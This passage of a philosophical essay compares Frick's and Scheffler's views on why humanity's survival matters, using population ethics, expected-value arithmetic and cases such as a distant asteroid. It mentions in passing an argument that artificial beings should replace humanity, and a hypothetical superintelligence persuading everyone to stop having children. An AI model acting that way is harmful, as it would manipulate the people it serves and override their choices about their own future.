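Suppose the drug gets into the water supply by accident, and a few years later somebody finds an antidote that would restore both fertility and the old concern for the future. Everyone is content, and nobody loves humanity any more. Do they have a reason to take the antidote? Frick says they have the same moral reason as before, whether or not they can see it. On Scheffler's view, they no longer have reasons of love. Their work may have lost some of its value without their noticing, but he is unsure how far the value of most activities depends on a human future. They clearly still have the weaker, attachment-independent kind of reason.

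Frick's answer seems better, because these people's contentment is part of what makes the case disturbing. But anyone who is disturbed by it is still attached to humanity themselves, so their reaction doesn't show that the reason would be as strong without that attachment.

Frick defends only a pro tanto reason to ensure that humanity survives, which other reasons can outweigh, so on his account a future of unending misery need not be better than extinction. He would therefore agree with Scheffler about a theory mentioned in a footnote to the 2012 lectures, on which human existence has so much impersonal value that every outcome with humanity in it is better than every outcome without. Scheffler finds that theory implausible.

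### What has to survive?

If adding any one person is neutral, Frick has to explain what makes humanity more than a long series of people. Near the end of his article, he imagines generations that live like mayflies, each starting from scratch with no knowledge that anyone came before. The species survives, but he thinks that "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost", including cultural traditions, a sense of history and the relationships between parents and children. On this view, humanity lasts somewhat as a language does, by being passed from one person to another.

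Scheffler, too, thinks of humanity as a chain of generations, each connected to its neighbours by time and by cause and effect. Crocker (2021), in a blog post on the 2018 book, doubts that biological descent should matter so much, and would be about as interested in the flourishing of people many centuries from now if none of them were Crocker's descendants. Frick's mayfly example suggests that descent isn't enough, either, because the mayflies could all be descended from us and still have lost most of what we wanted to preserve.

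Even if descent matters less than culture, Scheffler doubts that nonhuman successors would seem just as good as human ones. He considers a new species of nonhuman persons that suddenly appears on earth as human beings die out. He thinks they might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours. But people like to picture the future as a place where they would still feel at home if they could be there, and he doubts that this species would offer that. Sharing our values wouldn't be enough, because we want human beings to survive even though we know that their values will change in ways we might not welcome.

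R. Jay Wallace, a moral philosopher who cites both men, argues that the humanity we love is "enriched", meaning a species with a history of sustaining cultural and personal meanings rather than a merely biological group. Loving it gives people a reason to care about future generations, but not directly about what happens to each future individual. Wallace also sees some basis here for unease about using genetics to improve human nature, because achievements in sport, art and science depend on human limits and might lose much of their value if people removed those limits.

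Finneron-Burns offers the most definite answer. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and concludes that it has ended in each of four test cases. In the first, a catastrophe leaves too few people to rebuild. In the second, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In the third, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. In the fourth, people upload their minds to computers, or conscious artificial intelligence takes their place, and the machines go on making art and scientific discoveries.

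The third verdict is hard to accept. If the government fell after a century and people's lives improved, we would say that humanity had recovered, not that it had come back into existence. A simpler view is that humanity can survive without flourishing, but that flourishing is part of what makes its survival worth wanting. Finneron-Burns notes that Frick doesn't make clear which of these views he holds.

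Finneron-Burns disagrees about the machines with Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who would count suitable successors as part of humanity. Derek Shiller goes further and argues that we should engineer our own extinction to make room for artificial beings with better lives. Finneron-Burns replies that it may matter *to us* that human beings do the reasoning and creating, because we feel a kinship with our own kind. Scheffler could accept this reason as it stands, since it is based on attachment.

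Frick's position is less clear, because he leaves open whether posthuman descendants would count as humanity's survival. Machines could in principle have all the features he values in humanity, such as language, moral sensitivity and art. But he wants to preserve humanity, and someone who cherishes a thing doesn't regard an equally good replacement as its survival. A population that changed slowly while passing on its history would seem to preserve humanity, whereas machines that arrived just as we died out would seem to replace it. Uploads are harder to classify, because they would keep people's memories and traditions after every human body had gone.

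## How much does extinction risk matter on each account?

Anyone who accepts the additional-lives argument can answer this question by multiplying. Greaves, reviewing Scheffler's 2018 book, gives 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) as a fairly conservative estimate of how many people will live if humanity avoids early extinction. Suppose something raises the chance of imminent extinction by 0.00001%, or one in ten million. The expected loss is the number of lives at stake times the added chance of losing them:

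10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁹

That is a billion lives, roughly a tenth of the people now alive. On this view, a risk too small for anyone to worry about in daily life can be worth an enormous effort to avoid.

Even a welfarist might hesitate to multiply like this. Mogensen points out that it assumes risk neutrality, or caring only about the average result of a gamble and not about how widely the results vary. Someone more cautious might think humanity's survival is riskier than its extinction. Without us, animals could go on suffering for another one or two billion years at most, until the brightening sun boiled the seas away, whereas humanity could spread suffering much further. Also, if the usual axioms of rational choice apply to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, they imply a limit on how much any outcome can count. Total welfare has no limit, so a rational person could not value lives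 strictly in proportion to their number. Mogensen acknowledges that many philosophers find this conclusion incredible.

Frick has a more basic reason not to multiply. He accepts the neutrality intuition, so on his account the happiness of 10¹⁶ extra people does not make extinction any worse. Extinction would be the loss of humanity, and there is only one humanity, however many people it will contain. He could still multiply humanity's value by the chance of losing it, but he would first have to say how great that value is.

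For Scheffler, much of what is at stake belongs to people who already exist. Suppose extinction would deprive each of the eight billion people now alive of much of what makes their activities worthwhile. A one-in-ten-million chance of that is comparable to depriving 800 people of it for certain. Scheffler doesn't make this calculation, and his reasons of love would add something to the total. But love of humanity doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people who might be born, so nothing in his view would raise the figure from 800 to a billion.

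### Five cases

The table applies both accounts to five cases. "Stated" means the author gives the verdict himself, at least in general terms, and "inferred" means it follows from his view.

| Case | Frick | Scheffler |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone learns that the last generation has been born | Humanity, which is valuable for its own sake, will be lost (stated) | A catastrophe, which also drains value from the lives of the living (stated) |
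| Near-term extinction risk rises by one in ten million | Some reason to prevent the rise, of unknown strength (inferred) | Some reason to prevent it, but nobody loses heart (inferred) |
| A preventable asteroid will strike in several thousand years | A moral reason to prevent the strike (stated) | Reasons of love to prevent it, but hardly any reasons of interest (inferred) |
| Each generation is half as large, but humanity lasts as long | No loss in itself (stated) | No loss in itself, if people flourish (inferred) |
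| Survival requires several generations of lives not worth living | The misery may outweigh or cancel the reason to continue (stated) | Attachment to humanity conflicts with the wish that people flourish (inferred) |

Frick and Scheffler agree about the last generation, but Scheffler counts a harm to the living that Frick's argument does not include. Torres (2025) separates this harm from the loss of humanity itself in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, an article on what would be bad about extinction caused by an artificial intelligence far more capable than people. Some philosophers count only the suffering and early deaths involved in *going* extinct, while others think that *being* extinct is a further loss. Torres leans towards the narrower view but cites Scheffler in explaining both. The despair of people who knew the end was coming would make going extinct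 worse than an ordinary catastrophe, and the end of singing, friendship and jokes would be a further loss. If the AI used good arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and nobody suffered as a result, only the further loss would remain. Torres does not discuss Frick, but Frick's argument is about this further loss.

Frick and Scheffler disagree most sharply with the additional-lives view about smaller generations. If every future generation were half as large and its members no happier, 5 × 10¹⁵ people would never live. By Greaves's arithmetic, that is as bad as a fifty per cent chance of immediate extinction. Hardly anyone would think it that bad. Frick can explain why with his distinction between preserving and promoting. Scheffler can say that the chain of generations would be just as long.

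It is less obvious that it matters how long humanity lasts. In *A good exit*, Handfield compares two complete histories of a species. In one, a population about the size of New York's lasts a fairly short time, and in the other, a population about the size of Swindon's lasts far longer. Both histories contain the same number of lives, and each life in one has an equally good counterpart in the other. Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer history, though he admits that it is hard to argue about intrinsic value without begging the question. Frick would presumably prefer it. But his reason for preserving humanity applies to people within a history, who already have a humanity to preserve. Someone comparing the two histories from outside could be indifferent between them and still think that the people in the shorter one had a reason to keep humanity going.

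### An asteroid thousands of years away

Suppose astronomers discover that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in five thousand years, and that only people now alive can prevent it. Frick uses a threat of this kind to argue that Scheffler's account is incomplete. On that account, our interest in posterity weakens the further ahead we look. Cancer researchers, for example, need there to be patients after they die, but their work would lose almost nothing to the asteroid, because a cure found this century would save people for thousands of years before it struck. So if our reasons came only from our stake in the future, we could hardly justify an expensive effort to stop the asteroid. Frick thinks we should make that effort, because the strike would destroy humanity whether or not it affected anything we are doing now.

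Frick is right that this stake fades. Handfield observes that if people gave up philosophy shortly after his own death, it would threaten his projects much more than Plato's. He concludes that the last few generations have the strongest reasons to prolong the species. He mentions a more extreme reading of Scheffler, on which our activities have value only if infinitely many generations carry them on, but he considers this unnecessary to the view. He assumes it is enough that others continue our projects for a substantial but finite time. The extreme reading would give us an urgent interest in stopping the asteroid, but it would also lead directly to Johnston's Ponzi objection.

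Scheffler discusses the distant future in his remarks on *Annie Hall*, in which a doctor tries to reassure Alvy that the universe won't end for billions of years. Scheffler isn't sure that people have a reason for being content with an indefinitely long future rather than an endless one. He guesses that they simply don't know how to fit billions of years into their thinking about what matters, because they judge significance on a much smaller scale.

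This doesn't answer Frick, who asks whether people have reason to prevent a very distant end, not why they fail to worry about one. Scheffler also can't say that the asteroid would be disturbing because it puts a date on humanity's end and so makes the future no longer indefinite. Alvy's universe is going to end too, and people carry on regardless. Scheffler's guess about scale doesn't help with the asteroid either, because five thousand years, about as long as people have been writing, is not unimaginably long.

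In the lectures, Scheffler also suggests that people join traditions partly to preserve what they value for longer than any one person could, and that they can see themselves as custodians for people who will share their values. This gives them a way to feel at home in a future they won't see, and could easily make them care about the next few centuries. But few of today's traditions are likely to survive for five thousand years in a recognisable form, so this concern would probably fade too, only more slowly.

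Scheffler's later view does better. In the 2018 book, he wants the chain of generations to continue indefinitely, and his reasons of love don't depend on whether our projects succeed. Someone who loves an old city might learn that a dam planned for this year will flood it five centuries from now. Nobody they know will be there, and their own life in the city will be no worse, but they still have a reason to oppose the dam because it would destroy the city they love. Someone who loves humanity has the same kind of reason to stop the asteroid.

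So Frick's objection succeeds against reasons of interest, but not against Scheffler's view as a whole. Still, Scheffler can't guarantee that the reason to act will be strong. People might love humanity mainly as they know it and care little about what becomes of it in five thousand years. On his account, they would then have only a faint reason of love to act, together with the weaker reason that humanity's value gives everyone. Frick's reason doesn't vary with their feelings. Hiller remarks that Scheffler's original argument, if it were sound, would support at least a limited form of longtermism, the view that the long-term future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Reasons of interest alone would support only a very limited form.

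The afterlife conjecture also suggests a reason to deflect the asteroid that does not depend on *our* attachments. The people living just before it struck would lose heart in the way Scheffler predicts, and many would die young, and we could spare them that. This would seem pointless to Lenman, because some generation has to be the last. Handfield replies that postponing extinction benefits the people who would otherwise have been last, and does not make the new last generation worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed. He has in mind people trying to postpone their own extinction. If his argument also works for people thousands of years away, even a welfarist who rejects the additional-lives argument could accept this reason.

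### Could the reasons reverse?

Suppose humanity can survive only if several generations lead lives not worth living, after which things improve. On the additional-lives view, their misery may well be justified, because the happy generations that follow would outnumber the wretched ones. Frick can't argue this way, because on his view only the value of humanity itself could make up for the misery.

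Mogensen shows that the asymmetry between happy and miserable lives is more permissive than it looks. Suppose that only Afryea exists, with a well-being of 5. Adding Beom-seok and Csaba at 1 each is neutral, so the world is no worse. If Beom-seok's well-being were instead −1 and Csaba's 5, the same three people would exist and Csaba would gain more than Beom-seok lost, so this seems to be an improvement. It follows that the last outcome is not worse than the world with Afryea alone, even though Beom-seok's life is not worth living. A future with some miserable people in it therefore need not be worse than extinction. This is little comfort in the case of the wretched generations, however, because there whole generations of miserable people are created so that humanity can continue, rather than some miserable people existing among many with good lives.

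Handfield thinks that if the species lasts long enough, people will almost certainly face a choice of this kind. He uses a simple model in which a generation's well-being (w) has two parts:

w = p + s

Here p stands for goods that a generation produces and enjoys within its own time, and s for goods that it gets from later generations carrying on its projects. The value of s depends on how many later generations there are and what they do, so a generation can benefit itself by having successors. But if conditions are bad enough, p will be so low for the successors that it would be better, from an impartial point of view, if they never existed. Their parents would still have strong reasons of their own to have children, despite the impartial reason not to.

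Conditions will eventually be that bad. The earth will become too hot to live on long before the sun engulfs it in about five billion years, and people who escaped to other solar systems would meet a similar fate. Handfield adds that if creating people with wretched lives counts as harming them, it may be wrong to create them to save our own projects, in which case extinction would be morally required. He also warns that the last generations may be slow to see this because they have the most to lose. His warning applies especially to Scheffler's reasons of interest, which are strongest for the people who would have to give up having descendants.

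Handfield accepts that people may also have reasons to conserve particular valuable things, as Cohen describes. He expects those reasons to stay about as strong as they are now, while the reasons to end the species grow until they far outweigh them. Frick could agree, since he defends only a pro tanto reason to preserve humanity, which other reasons can outweigh. His reason would not become a reason to destroy humanity, just as someone who agrees to put down a suffering dog doesn't stop cherishing the dog.

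None of this does much to weaken the case for preventing extinction now. Handfield's argument applies only when *all* later generations will probably have terrible lives. He thinks that even after severe climate change or a nuclear war, people would have a real chance of outlasting the hardship and flourishing again, and that this later flourishing could outweigh ten or twenty bad generations. Frick needs a different reason for people to endure the hardship, and he can appeal only to the value of what would survive.

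### How strong are the reasons?

Frick says that he has no worked-out view of how strong the reason to preserve humanity is, or of what sacrifices it could require. This is a serious gap for anyone deciding what to do about a one-in-ten-million risk. People who agree that humanity should survive can still disagree about whether to spend the next million pounds on asteroid detection or on hospitals.

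Final value does not always give us reasons strong enough to justify great sacrifices. Handfield imagines that a meteorite is about to kill everyone and vaporise every work of art. In a variant, the contents of the Uffizi Gallery in Florence outlast humanity by some years, but one person gets a painful kick in the shins before the end. Handfield finds it very hard to believe that preserving the paintings would be worth the kick. If paintings are valuable for their own sake, as Frick thinks, that value seems to count for little when nobody is left to see them. Humanity is different because, as long as it survives, there are people to appreciate it and everything else.

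Mogensen raises a more technical difficulty for anyone who combines Frick's view with the neutrality intuition. Greedy neutrality can cancel out not only harms, as Broome complained, but also benefits. In the first outcome, Afryea again exists alone at 5. In the second, Afryea has 6 and Beom-seok exists at 1. The second ought to be better than the first, because Afryea is better off and adding Beom-seok is neutral. In a third outcome, both have 5. The third is better than the second, because the total is higher and the two are equally well off. But it is not better than the first, because the only difference is the addition of Beom-seok. The second therefore can't be better than the first, even though Afryea is better off in it. In the same way, the neutral addition of billions of new people might cancel out the good of humanity's survival.

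This would be a serious problem for Frick if he claimed that humanity's survival makes the world better overall, but his main claim is about how people should respond to something valuable. You can have a reason to keep a promise even if keeping it doesn't make the world better, and Frick can say the same about preserving humanity. However, if survival doesn't make the world better, we can't measure the strength of the reason to preserve humanity by how much better survival makes the world, and Frick offers no other measure.

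Mogensen also doubts that humanity deserves to be cherished in this way. Cohen thought that people should conserve only what is valuable on the whole, which rules out unjust institutions even if they have some good features. Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust it would no longer be "a special tragedy" if humankind ended. Anyone who wants to conserve valuable things also has a particular complaint against human beings, because over the past five hundred years, Mogensen reports, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have died out at least as fast as species did in the five great mass extinctions.

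These are good reasons to change how people behave, but weaker reasons to stop caring whether people survive. People can be ashamed of a family or country that has done terrible things without wanting it to end. The losses of other species do limit Frick's argument, however. If forests and species are also valuable for their own sake, the reason to preserve humanity has to be weighed against reasons of the same kind to preserve them.

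Scheffler's account has a different gap, which concerns probabilities. In his thought experiments, people *know* that humanity is about to end, but real decisions involve risks, and he does not say how high the risk would have to be before people began to lose heart. It would clearly have to be much higher than one in ten million. Scheffler says at the start of the lectures that human life could end suddenly at any time, but that he normally takes it for granted that it will go on.

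If only people's confidence mattered, they would lose nothing from a small rise in the risk. But if the evaluative dependency thesis is true, a researcher who never hears about a growing danger still has something to lose from it. People would have a reason to reduce even small risks, although it would still be unclear how much they should give up to do so.

Scheffler comes closest to saying what he would sacrifice for humanity's survival when he considers a choice between dying sooner, with humanity surviving, and living longer as the last person on earth. He would not hesitate to die sooner, but mainly because life alone would be worthless to him. He would also rather die along with everyone else than live on by himself, so his choice is little evidence of what he would sacrifice for humanity. On the practical question, he says only that recognising how much we depend on future generations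 might make us more determined to deal with climate change and the spread of nuclear weapons. He thinks we are fortunate to be able to do something about humanity's survival, when we can do nothing to survive our own deaths.
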